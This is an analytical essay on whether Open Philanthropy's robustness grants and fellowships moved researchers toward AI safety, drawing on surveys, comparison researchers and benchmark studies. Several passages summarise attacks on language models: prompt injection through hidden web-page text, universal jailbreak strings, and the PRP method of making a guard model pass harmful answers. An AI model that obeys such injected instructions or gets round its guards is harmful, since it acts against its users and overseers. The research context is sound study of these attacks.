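Two of Open Philanthropy's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, looked back on its early AI grants in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025). They explain that in 2015 the field was so new that there were few obvious ways to help. Open Philanthropy was unsure, for example, whether tighter regulation would raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe. It therefore paid for academic research, new institutions and ways to train people. It gave grantees a lot of freedom and funded many who disagreed with each other about the risks and how to reduce them.

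Berger and Oehlsen consider that disagreement a strength of the approach. It also makes the approach hard to evaluate, because a grantee who decided that the funder was wrong about alignment could still count as a success. Berger and Oehlsen do not report how many academic grantees went on to work on safety, or what those grantees would have done without the grants. To show that experts increasingly agree about the risks, they mention that the well-known researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell have turned toward safety. None of the three held a robustness grant, and Berger and Oehlsen do not credit any funding for the change.

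The funder still values adversarial robustness, but for a different reason. Open Philanthropy's earlier list of research topics focused on models that fail on unfamiliar inputs or learn the wrong objective. In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen listed robustness research, alongside defences against jailbreaks, among the ways to stop users from accessing a model's dangerous capabilities. A professor who has moved from image classifiers to jailbreaks therefore fits the funder's current priorities well, even if they have never worried about a model with goals of its own.

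The funder's other recent statements are more confident but less specific. In an essay encouraging other donors to support the field, Coefficient Giving writes that ten years of grantmaking have shown that well-targeted philanthropy can "meaningfully reduce worst-case risks from advanced AI". It also says it can typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. That estimate is about what new money could do now, so it can't be used to judge a robustness grant from 2021. Coefficient Giving also has an obvious reason to describe its record favourably, because it is trying to attract donors.

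The AI Fellowship would also be hard to review because its stated aims are so broad. When Open Philanthropy announced the 2022 class, it wrote that it wanted to support a few promising researchers and build a community that valued "trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence". Funding the fellows more or less achieved the first aim. To test the second, a reviewer would have to ask the fellows whether they stayed in touch, what they argued about and whether any of it changed their plans.

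### What grantees say changed their minds

Kolter's public remarks show his views over about two and a half years. In December 2023, he gave a talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, on the jailbreak method that he and his colleagues had published that summer. He told the audience that he had worked on adversarial attacks for a long time and thought he had finally left the subject, "but just when you think you're out, they pull you back in" (Kolter, 2023).

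This was a joke, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that the grant kept him committed to the subject. His three-year robustness grant probably began around 2021, so he may have thought he was done with adversarial attacks while he still had money to study robustness. Judging by the context, the chance to attack language models drew him back.

He also said that researchers had tried for ten years to fix the same weakness in image models and had made little or no progress. The available defences made the models so much worse at their ordinary tasks that nobody wanted to use them. Open Philanthropy had paid him to work on this problem, so his assessment is discouraging if the funding is judged by its most direct aim, which was to produce useful robustness results.

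Kolter then asked whether anyone should care about jailbreaks. He didn't think it mattered much if a chatbot explained how to hotwire a car, since anyone could find that online. He worried more about language models inside larger systems, where they read text from strangers. An attacker could hide instructions in text such as a web page, and the model might follow them. He accepted that brittle safety training could become a problem in itself if models became vastly more capable, but his main argument was about computer security.

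Fourteen months later, Kolter was more concerned about advanced AI. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (2025), a public conversation with the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, he described three kinds of danger that he expected to become pressing one after another. Outsiders can already trick an AI system into acting against its user. As models become more capable, users can do more harm with them, such as developing biological weapons. Eventually, people might lose control of the AI. Kolter wanted work on all three to start at once because the later dangers are so much greater.

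He said that loss of control had long seemed "very hypothetical" to him but was becoming "much more tangible", and that he might be late in recognizing this. Other people's research that he had considered speculative a few years earlier no longer seemed so to him. His is the clearest statement of a changed motive from any of the professors discussed here, and he had little to gain by admitting that he had been slow.

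Kolter's research topics had changed much less. He said he still worked mostly on the first two dangers and did little academic work on loss of control. He thought his research would help somewhat, since a system that follows directions better is easier to control, but that it would not be enough. He was also unsure how much any research lowered the risk of catastrophe, and said people's estimates were "all just vibes".

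He did not name a cause for his change of mind. The phrase "more tangible" suggests that he was reacting to what AI systems could do, and later that year he similarly told O'Brien that very few people, even those deeply involved in machine learning, had anticipated "the explosion of capabilities, the explosion of risks". But nobody in the conversation with Shlegeris asked him about his grants, so his not crediting them is weak evidence that they had no influence. He was also speaking to people who worried about AI risk, in a session published by FAR.AI, an organization that runs events and programmes to build the field. Years of contact with such people could have influenced him without his seeing it as an effect of funding.

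Kolter and Matt Fredrikson gave a more commercial explanation of their work in Latent Space's 2026 podcast *Red-Teaming after Mythos*. Fredrikson said that their company, Gray Swan, grew out of more than a decade of research at Carnegie Mellon on weaknesses in deep learning. The research must have begun well before Kolter's robustness grant. Fredrikson also traced one of their early papers directly to Ian Goodfellow's work on adversarial examples, so they came to the subject out of scientific curiosity before most of the safety money arrived.

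Kolter explained that AI would transform many industries but had weaknesses unlike those of ordinary software. He was especially worried that so many people depend on the same few models, because a single flaw could affect all of them at once. He and Fredrikson were promoting a company that sells protection against such flaws, so they had a reason to emphasize the danger. The explanation may still be true, since they had studied these flaws for years before they had anything to sell.

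Progress in AI has also made Kolter more optimistic about interpretability. He told the Latent Space podcast that interpretability research had fallen far behind the capabilities of models and was not yet really a science, but that AI coding agents might be able to run many of the experiments automatically. In the same answer, he said he supported programmes that bring more people into interpretability. So he evidently thinks field-building can be useful, even though he attributed his own optimism to the new tools.

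Aleksander Madry also cited increasingly capable AI when he returned to OpenAI in October 2026. But he had led a safety team there three years earlier, so this explains his return better than it explains why he first became interested in safety.

The fellows' profiles are also partly first-hand accounts, but they date from the moment of selection, so they can show what a student cared about before the fellowship but not what the fellowship changed. Thesis acknowledgements are written late enough to describe a change, but students customarily thank whoever paid for their doctorate, so a line of thanks to Open Philanthropy would not show whether the funding had changed a student's plans. A passage about a particular conversation or meeting that led to a new topic would be much better evidence, especially if the student's papers changed soon afterwards.

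### Surveys of people in the field

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020 to ask people what had influenced them. Open Philanthropy invited people whom its staff or advisers knew and expected to do a great deal of good, and up to 217 answered each question. Most were involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-term future and includes AI safety. About 39% had a doctorate or were working toward one.

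The survey asked respondents what had most increased the good they expected to do, and included questions about 34 specific organizations, writings and groups. Rose then divided the credit among them, giving organizations 60–70%, books and other writings 20–30%, and meetup groups and discussion platforms 10–20%. A question about each respondent's few largest influences also covered conversations with particular people.

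| Influence | Approximate share of credit |
|---|---|
| Organizations | 40% |
| Conversations and other direct contact with particular people | 30% |
| Books, blog posts and other writings | 15% |
| Meetup groups and discussion platforms | 10% |

The influences that did best across several measures included the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, university and local groups, and the writings of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer. None of the leading influences was a university research grant or doctoral fellowship. But Rose published only some of the numbers, partly to avoid ranking organizations publicly. Rose also thinks most of the influences date from 2015 to 2018. The AI Fellowship chose its first class in 2018 and most of the robustness grants came later, so the survey could hardly have detected their effects.

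The 30% for particular people is perhaps the most relevant result for the robustness grants. If a grant to a professor pays for a student, and the professor persuades that student to work on alignment, the student will probably credit the professor and may not know who provided the money. A survey about career influences could therefore miss the way Open Philanthropy hoped its grants to professors would work.

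The funder ran a second survey in 2023. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a member of its staff, respondents to the two surveys included employees of AI companies, staff at important AI organizations and promising people early in their careers. One section asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Answers included "my partner" and "inherent curiosity". An open question like this is better than a checklist, which can remind people of organizations they would not otherwise have mentioned.

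80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports what is probably the result most favourable to field-building. Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and more than 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. 80,000 Hours accepts that language models caused some of the field's growth, but believes the field would have grown much less without deliberate efforts to build it. 80,000 Hours is not neutral, since it was one of the organizations that respondents credited most in 2020.

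An invented example shows how little a figure like 60% reveals about cause and effect. Suppose 1,000 students are interested in AI safety. Of these, 600 take part in a field-building project and 400 do not, and 20% of each group end up working in the field. The project has had no effect at all. But a survey of everyone in the field would reach 120 participants and 80 non-participants. If every participant names the project as important, the share who credit it is:

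120 / (120 + 80) = 60%

If the project instead raised participants' chance of entering the field from 20% to 30%, the survey would reach 180 participants and 80 non-participants, and the participants' share would rise only to 180 / 260, or about 69%. A project that does nothing and one that increases entry by half would therefore produce fairly similar survey results. Telling them apart would require finding the students who never entered the field, and a survey of people working in it leaves them out.

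Rose acknowledges much of this problem, describing the 2020 survey as "primarily data about success stories". The survey collected very little information about people who started moving toward this kind of work and then turned away, or who might have entered it under different conditions, so it was also a poor guide to how often a programme puts people off.

*Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* includes a smaller survey of what 61 people connected with AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, planned to do next. The vast majority expected to look for a job, internship or fellowship, or to apply for, start or finish a degree such as a doctorate. Only two said they would seek funding. This suggests newcomers think more about finding a place to work than about winning grants, although a fellowship or funded doctorate also provides money.

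### Why people may misjudge what changed them

Even honest answers can be wrong, because people find it hard to reconstruct why they made a decision years ago. A researcher who now works on AI safety may remember an early conversation about the subject as a turning point and forget similar conversations that led nowhere. Someone who still works on image classifiers may have forgotten the same conversation. Progress in AI is also an easy explanation to give afterwards, because the arrival of ChatGPT is more memorable than the terms of a grant.

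Researchers also have reasons to shape their answers. Many still depend on philanthropic money. Kolter, for example, is now part of another funder's programme on trustworthy AI, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Zico Kolter*. A grantee hoping for a renewal will not want to tell the funder that the last grant made no difference. In public, grantees may have the opposite incentive, because scientists would usually rather credit the evidence than the money for changing their minds. They could therefore overstate the influence of funding in a private survey and understate it in an interview with a journalist.

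Kolter's remark that he thought he had stopped working on adversarial attacks could be checked against his group's papers and plans from 2021 to 2023. His account of loss of control is harder to check because his research changed so little.

The 14 robustness grantees and 41 AI fellows total only 54 people, because Aditi Raghunathan belongs to both groups. An independent interviewer could realistically approach all of them, including those who left AI safety or never entered it. The interviewer could promise not to pass individual answers to any funder and ask what each person planned to work on before the award, when that plan changed and who was involved. Old research proposals and emails would help to check the answers. The interviewer would also need to ask some rejected fellowship applicants the same questions, since they could describe what they did without the money.

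## Did robustness researchers without this money move the same way?

Three prominent robustness researchers without safety grants, Nicholas Carlini, Somesh Jha and Ian Goodfellow, also began attacking language models in 2023 and early 2024, within months of the funded professors. Their moves show that a researcher did not need one of these grants to go from work on images to work on jailbreaks, but a comparison group of three is too small to show how much the grants added.

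### Who belongs in the comparison group

The comparison group consists of researchers who were well known for robustness work before 2021 and had no known grant before 2022 from a foundation worried about advanced AI. Carlini, Goodfellow, Jha, Tom Goldstein and Eric Wong are obvious candidates. Funders do not publish every award, so any of them could have had undisclosed support.

Goldstein, a professor at the University of Maryland, has to be excluded from the comparison after chatbots arrived, because several of his laboratory's 2023 papers list Open Philanthropy among their funders. Wong has to be excluded too, because he did his doctorate with Zico Kolter and then worked as a postdoc with Aleksander Madry at MIT, probably while Madry had his robustness grant.

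Carlini is harder to classify. His doctoral supervisor at Berkeley, David Wagner, later received a robustness grant, but Carlini left for Google in 2018, probably well before that grant began. Goodfellow spent most of his career at large technology companies. He also worked for about a year at OpenAI when it was a small non-profit with a safety mission, so he had some contact with people worried about advanced AI.

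Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, did much of his work on robustness with US government money. In 2018, the National Science Foundation awarded about $10 million to a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, whose members included Jha, Percy Liang, Dawn Song and Dan Boneh. Three recipients of Open Philanthropy money therefore also had public funding for closely related research. Even if Open Philanthropy had never funded the field, somebody would have paid for a good deal of this work.

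### Carlini: the same habit, new targets

Carlini made his name by breaking other people's defences. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), he and Wagner looked for the smallest change δ that would make a classifier give an image x a label of the attacker's choice. They minimized

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

Here f is zero or less only if the classifier gives the chosen label, and c sets how much success counts relative to keeping the change small. They used the method to defeat defensive distillation, a defence that Jha had helped to develop. Its inventors had reported that it cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on essentially every image.

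Two years later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a single machine learning conference. Seven seemed strong mainly because they hid the gradients that attackers normally follow. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially.

Carlini turned to language models before ChatGPT was released. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), he and his colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce names, phone numbers and other text from its training data. This was privacy research and didn't require an interest in alignment.

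His work came closer to alignment in June 2023, when he and ten co-authors published *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?* They tested whether a model trained to be harmless would stay harmless if a user attacked it. The existing methods for attacking text mostly failed. To find out whether this meant the models were robust, the researchers built test cases in which they knew that a successful attack existed. The methods often missed it, so their failures were weak evidence of robustness. Models that also accepted pictures were easy to break, because the researchers could alter the pixels much as they had with image classifiers. They predicted that better attacks on text would work too, and Kolter's group published one a month later.

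Carlini has continued in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The defences included circuit breakers, from Kolter's group, and one from Wagner's. Carlini, who was not funded, was therefore testing the work of two funded researchers on the problem that Open Philanthropy by then wanted people to study.

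In 2025 Carlini moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. In a post on his website, he said he left mainly because it was difficult to publish security and privacy research at DeepMind. He presented the new job as a chance to continue his work on adversarial machine learning, and did not say he was turning to alignment. His research had changed much more in 2023.

### Jha and Goodfellow: one stayed, one left

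Jha came to robustness from computer security and has kept that perspective. He was still at Wisconsin in February 2024, when he, Neal Mangaokar, Ashish Hooda and others published *PRP*, an attack on chatbots that use a second model, the guard, to block answers that look harmful. The researchers found a string of text that made the guard pass almost any harmful answer that followed it, then wrote a prompt that got the chatbot to begin its answer with that string.

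This is quite similar to Jha's work on images, in which he and his colleagues looked for inputs that would fool a classifier. The guard is also a classifier, but it protects a product that the public uses. Judging by his papers, the new targets are enough to explain the change, and he does not seem to have announced a new motive.

Goodfellow has moved furthest from robustness. After the panda paper, he helped establish the subject through surveys, software and competitions. He also connected it to AI safety earlier than most. In a 2017 article for OpenAI, he and his co-authors described adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that researchers could start working on immediately. He later went to Apple and then Google DeepMind.

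Not everyone who had worked on adversarial examples went on to study jailbreaks. Ian Goodfellow's best-documented recent research is about nuclear fusion. Jonathan Citrin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2024) released *TORAX*, software that simulates how heat and particles move through the plasma in a fusion reactor.

Goldstein and Wong, the two candidates who had to be dropped, also turned to attacks on language models as the field did. Neel Jain, Avi Schwarzschild, Goldstein and others tested simple protections against Kolter's attack in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). One was to reject any prompt to which a language model assigns a very low probability, since the attack strings look like gibberish. In October 2023, Patrick Chao, Wong and others showed in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* that one language model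 can write jailbreaks for another, often in fewer than 20 attempts.

### Why language models moved both groups

Robustness researchers had wanted a more realistic problem for years. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer, Goodfellow and others pointed out that most papers assumed an attacker who could change each pixel only slightly, a restriction a real attacker would seldom face. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, redraw it or take a different one.

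Developers trained chatbots to refuse certain requests, and members of the public immediately tried to get around the refusals. Most earlier language models had no such restrictions. A successful attack on a chatbot was also easy to demonstrate, affected a product with millions of users, and could force a company to respond.

Companies also began to connect language models to email, web pages and other software. This exposed the models to the attack Kolter later described, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads. The programmer Simon Willison named it prompt injection in September 2022. It is hard to prevent because the model receives its instructions and the material it has to process as one sequence of text.

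The first academic papers came soon afterwards. Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro published *Ignore Previous Prompt* in November 2022, about two weeks before the release of ChatGPT. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that text hidden on a web page could take control of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. Most of the robustness researchers discussed here began similar work within a year.

| Researcher | Robustness grant from Open Philanthropy? | An early paper on attacks against language models | Date |
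|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | None known | *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?* | June 2023 |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Yes | The same paper | June 2023 |
| Kolter | Yes | *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* | July 2023 |
| Chaowei Xiao | Yes | *AutoDAN* | October 2023 |
| Cihang Xie | Yes | *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?* | November 2023 |
| Wagner | Yes | *Jatmo* (a defence against prompt injection) | December 2023 |
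| Jha | None known | *PRP* | February 2024 |

All seven published within about eight months of each other. Xie's first grant began 19 months before Xiao's, but their papers came out only a month apart. This suggests that the cause was language models, not the grants. The table includes only people who took up the new problem, so it is evidence of when they moved, not of what share of each group did.

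Competitions at NeurIPS shifted from image classifiers to language models over the same period. In 2017, Google researchers including Goodfellow ran a contest in which teams attacked and defended image classifiers. In 2023, another contest asked teams to find prompts that would make a language model misbehave. The 2024 programme included a Competition for LLM and Agent Safety, and Open Philanthropy's *Mila AI safety research* lists a grant of $30,000 for its prizes. That grant supported a change that was already well under way.

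Safety funding may still have had some influence on the common cause itself. Researchers concerned about alignment helped develop training from human feedback, the main method for teaching chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Some did so at OpenAI, which received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017. If that work made chatbots useful sooner, philanthropy could have changed what robustness researchers studied, whether or not they had grants.

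### Who signed the public statements

Papers are weak evidence of motive. Signatures on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) are closer to stated beliefs, and they make the groups easy to compare because everyone signed the same sentence about the risk of extinction. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, signatories confirmed their names by email or through personal contact.

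A second statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared in July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. Only employees of leading AI companies could sign it, and 1,171 had done so by the end of the month. A slightly earlier copy of the list, posted on GitHub by akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous.

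| Group | Named near the top of the 2023 statement | Named on the 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| 14 robustness grantees | Song, Xie | Song |
| 3 comparison researchers | Goodfellow | None |
| 41 AI fellows | Hendrycks, Perez, Burns, Brown, Maddison, Lyle | Perez, Janner, Jenner |

The 2023 column covers only the several hundred names that the Center for AI Safety displays first. Many more people signed, so anyone missing from the column may appear further down the full list.

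Two of 14 grantees (14%) and one of three comparison researchers (33%) are among those first signatories. If three of these 17 people were picked at random, at least one would come from the comparison group 46% of the time, so the difference is no evidence that either group was more worried about extinction.

The 2026 letter is even weaker evidence, because few of these people could sign it. Most are professors. Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI's non-profit but is not one of the company's researchers, and Madry was partway through his five-month absence from OpenAI. Dimitris Tsipras, Shibani Santurkar and Carlini had joined companies whose employees could sign, but any of them may have signed anonymously, or may have been worried about AI but disagreed with the letter's request.

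Song is the only robustness grantee named on both lists. She explained her second signature in a comment, when she was a vice president for AI research at Meta. Like Kolter and Madry, she pointed to what AI systems could do, writing that her group's tests had shown AI agents finding and exploiting weaknesses in real software, and that progress was speeding up. But she called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world might never need. She had no reason to mention her grant in such a comment, so its absence is weak evidence about whether the grant influenced her.

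The measure may also favour people with links to safety funders. Open Philanthropy had funded the organization that collected the 2023 signatures, and Dan Hendrycks, a former AI fellow, directed it. Dustin Moskovitz, who provided much of Open Philanthropy's money, and Holden Karnofsky, its co-chief executive, both signed the statement. Grantees were probably more likely to hear about the statement early and had more reason to please the people behind it. Even so, only two of the 14 appear among the first names.

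The fellows' signatures are more surprising. Three of the seven members of the first class signed at least one of the statements, Noam Brown and Chris Maddison in 2023 and Michael Janner in 2026. None of the three works mainly on safety. Goodfellow also signed, although his published research had moved to fusion. Researchers can take the risks seriously and still work on something else. But the fellows' signatures could reflect views they held before the fellowship.

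### What three researchers can establish

The comparison is most useful against the strong claim that robustness researchers would have stayed with image classifiers without Open Philanthropy's money. Carlini and Jha are each good counterexamples, and one or two cases are enough to show that a grant was not necessary.

Two of the three comparison researchers took up attacks on language models, but three people are too few to estimate how much a grant changed the odds of doing so. Even if they were a random sample of unfunded robustness researchers, the 95% confidence interval for the share who did so would run from about 9% to 99%. They aren't a random sample, because they were chosen partly for their fame, and famous researchers can usually find money for whatever they want to study.

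The funded and unfunded researchers are also hard to separate. Carlini wrote his June 2023 paper with Schmidt, who had a robustness grant, and Florian Tramèr, who had shared Open Philanthropy's gift for security research. Jha once supervised Matt Fredrikson, who later founded Gray Swan AI with Kolter. Xiao moved to Jha's university, bringing the rest of his grant. Later in 2023, Carlini, Jha, Song, Hendrycks and others wrote up a workshop on the security risks of generative AI. If the grants influenced their recipients, some of that influence could easily have reached Carlini and Jha.

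The grants could also have affected the kind of research people did after moving to language models. Grantees might have been more likely than others to ask why training fails to control a model, rather than look for one more working jailbreak. The published work doesn't show an obvious difference. Carlini's 2023 paper addressed a question about alignment as directly as Kolter's did, and neither researcher then made deceptive models or loss of control his main subject. Madry's study of hidden reasoning at OpenAI came closer to those subjects than anything by the three comparison researchers, but his job there explains this at least as well as his grant does.

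On the available evidence, the funded laboratories would probably have made much of their move from images to language models without this money. The funding could still have had a modest effect on how quickly people moved, how many students they took with them or how seriously they thought about more capable systems.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both became leading public voices on the dangers of AI in 2023. Bengio had received money from Open Philanthropy through his institute, while Hinton had no known grant from it. Neither is a robustness researcher, but comparing them shows how easily one could give a grant too much credit for a change like Bengio's.

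Bengio was the one who received this money. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $2.4 million over four years to his institute in Montreal, now called Mila, for research on the risks of advanced AI. Of this, $1.6 million was for Bengio and his collaborators, and the rest was for two professors at McGill University. Bengio's share came to $400,000 a year, which he had said was the most he could use productively for safety research. Open Philanthropy hoped that the many talented students who passed through his laboratory would take an interest in safety. It later gave Mila another $2 million over two years for the same purpose.

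Bengio's warnings came after these grants, but he attributes his change of mind to ChatGPT. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he wrote that it had made him think human-level AI could be much closer than he had expected. He also wrote about how hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work could be dangerous, and about his concern for his family's future.

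Hinton gave a similar reason for changing his public position. He left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak more freely about the risks of AI, according to Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*. He told the New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had also come to suspect that digital systems might learn better than brains do, partly because many copies of a model can share what each of them learns. Since Hinton changed his position in the same year as Bengio and for much the same reason, Bengio's grant is not needed to explain when Bengio changed his.

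The grant may still have influenced Bengio. It paid for safety research in his laboratory for several years before ChatGPT, and already knowing people who studied the problem may have made the warnings easier for him to take seriously. But his interest began before the grant. Open Philanthropy noted in 2017 that his views on AI safety already overlapped significantly with its own.

Participants in an online discussion of the award, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, offered two explanations for that earlier interest. One remembered Bengio as "pretty dismissive" of AI safety three years before, and thought a 2017 Future of Life Institute conference had changed his mind. Another gave much of the credit to David Krueger, a student who organized safety meetings at MILA. These are casual recollections, but if they are right, the conference and Krueger had interested Bengio in AI safety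 before Open Philanthropy's first payment arrived.

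## Did the money build commitment to safety or subsidize ordinary machine learning?

Philanthropic money subsidizes ordinary machine learning if it pays for research that would have happened anyway and that does little for the donor's aims. Critics have mostly made this criticism of academic safety research in general, but much of it also applies to Open Philanthropy's robustness grants.

### The subsidy charge

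The most familiar part of the charge is that recipients relabel their existing work as safety research. In an online discussion, *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a commenter whom others call Steven considered what would happen if donors endowed a professorship in the safety of AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. He suspected the university would spend the money on whatever its professors were already doing and "shoehorn" the words "AGI safety" into press releases and CVs.

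*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that researchers have an incentive to present their work as safety research in grant applications to please grantmakers, even if it mainly makes models more capable. Reputation can also lead to mislabelling, since people tend to count a paper as safety research if a famous safety researcher wrote it. Open Philanthropy had already worried about relabelling in 2017.

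Steven made an exception for particular projects led by named professors, which a funder can judge on their merits. The robustness grants only partly fit this exception, because they went to named professors but the public grant descriptions contain almost no detail about the projects. Still, the accusation of relabelling doesn't fit well, because the recipients took money for robustness research and then did robustness research. The more serious charge is that Open Philanthropy may have got the research it asked for, but paid for work that someone else would have funded.

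Robustness researchers had other sources of money. The National Science Foundation awarded about $10 million to a single center for trustworthy machine learning, more than all of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants combined, and Google employed both Ian Goodfellow and Nicholas Carlini. But a few large companies' interest in the research did not mean that industry as a whole could defend against adversarial attacks. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organizations knew about adversarial examples but lacked the tools to study or prevent such attacks, and respondents remarked that the subject "looks futuristic".

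According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, US federal agencies have limited interest in funding alignment research. So a professor who wanted to study attacks on image classifiers could probably get government money, while one who wanted to study how people might lose control of AI would have had more trouble. The charge that philanthropists subsidized ordinary machine learning is therefore stronger against their robustness grants than against their alignment grants, because governments already supported robustness research.

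The last part of the charge is that the results improved products. Cihang Xie did use adversarial examples to make classifiers more accurate, and Ludwig Schmidt's datasets help developers train capable models. But Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Carlini and Florian Tramèr, argue in *Position* that after a decade of work even the "toy" problem of resisting tiny changes to images remains largely unsolved. If they are right, defences against such changes cannot have done much for products. That failure is little comfort to the funder, but a critic can't easily claim both that the research on defences failed and that it gave companies a valuable subsidy.

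### Do safety benchmarks just measure capability?

Ren and colleagues tested a related suspicion, that safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. If a benchmark does, a company can raise its score by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing. Dan Hendrycks, the former AI fellow, co-wrote the paper, so the criticism came from inside the field.

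They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled the tests so that each had the same average and spread. They then looked for the weighted sum of tests on which the models differed most:

capability score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₂b₁₂

Here each b is a model's rescaled score on one test and each w is the weight of that test. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the models. The researchers next ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. If there are no ties, its formula is

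ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A value near 1 means that more capable models nearly always get better safety scores, and a negative value means that they tend to get worse ones. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.4 as low.

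About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to track capability closely. The results for robustness depended on the kind of test.

| Test | What a model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Language questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 0.815 |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and other changes aimed at earlier models | 0.655 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger attacks of the same kind | 0.458 |
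| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 0.979 |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to get around refusals | −0.314 |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model writes | −0.428 |
| GCG | Jailbreaks from the method of Zico Kolter's group | −0.284 |
| PGD | Small pixel changes that follow a classifier's gradients | −0.418 |

For the two image tests, the measure of capability was accuracy on ordinary photographs.

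More capable models did better on fixed sets of hard examples, but not against jailbreaks or attacks that follow a model's gradients. The robustness grantees mostly worked on gradient-based attacks, so by this test their core subject was largely not capability research under another name. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, had already called robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance". Alignment research did worse in one respect, since two popular measures of how well chatbots satisfy people's preferences correlated with capability at 0.787 and 0.621.

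Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark with a low correlation may not measure anything important. A project tested on a benchmark with a high correlation was not necessarily capability research either, because a method can make one model safer without making it more capable. The sample was also small, at 26 models. The 95% confidence interval for the result on Kolter's method runs from about −0.6 to 0.1, and it was calculated as if the models were independent, although several came from the same developers. The data are better evidence against a strong positive link than for a negative one.

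Later work suggests that such results can depend on how a benchmark is scored. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, models judge whether the record of an agent's actions is unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, when safe and unsafe records were weighted equally, but only 0.16 when the score measured only how often models recognized safe records.

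R-Judge's headline score has a stranger problem. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets

2π / (1 + π)

where π is the share of records that really are unsafe. With π at 52.7%, the program scores 0.69 without reading anything, which beats five of the 21 real models. Wang and colleagues also saw an apparent trade-off between two benchmarks among seven models (a correlation of −0.64) disappear when they had 18 (0.02). A funder who wants to know whether its grantees made AI safer should be wary of any single score.

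Their strongest result is more encouraging for robustness research. Models that resisted harmful requests on AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, also tended to resist a separate set of jailbreaks. The correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge, so the two tests seem to measure something in common that a knowledge exam doesn't. AgentHarm's lead author is Maksym Andriushchenko, one of the 2022 AI fellows.

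*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 such benchmarks and notes preliminary evidence from several that more capable models are more vulnerable to attackers or misbehave more without being attacked. If that holds up, companies will not solve the problem just by making models more capable, which gives a safety funder a reason to pay for the research.

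### The case for the money

Supporters of the grants can accept that most professors kept their topics and still argue that alignment needed respectable allies. David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their attitude to people's suspicion of someone who wants to recruit them to a religion. A grant to Aleksander Madry or Dawn Song associated the phrase "AI safety" with an established subject and a well-known researcher.

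Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to the MATS training programme have risen about twentyfold in three years. Most of that rise must have come after ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the earlier grants. Those grants could have made it easier for interested students to take up the subject, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Funding academics may also have made the field less insular. An article in Transformer describes a safety community concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members often share funders, offices and friends. They exchange ideas quickly, but their work gets less scrutiny from outsiders. Professors with reputations outside that community have more freedom to disagree. The article criticizes the community even though Coefficient Giving, a central funder in it, is also Transformer's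 main funder.

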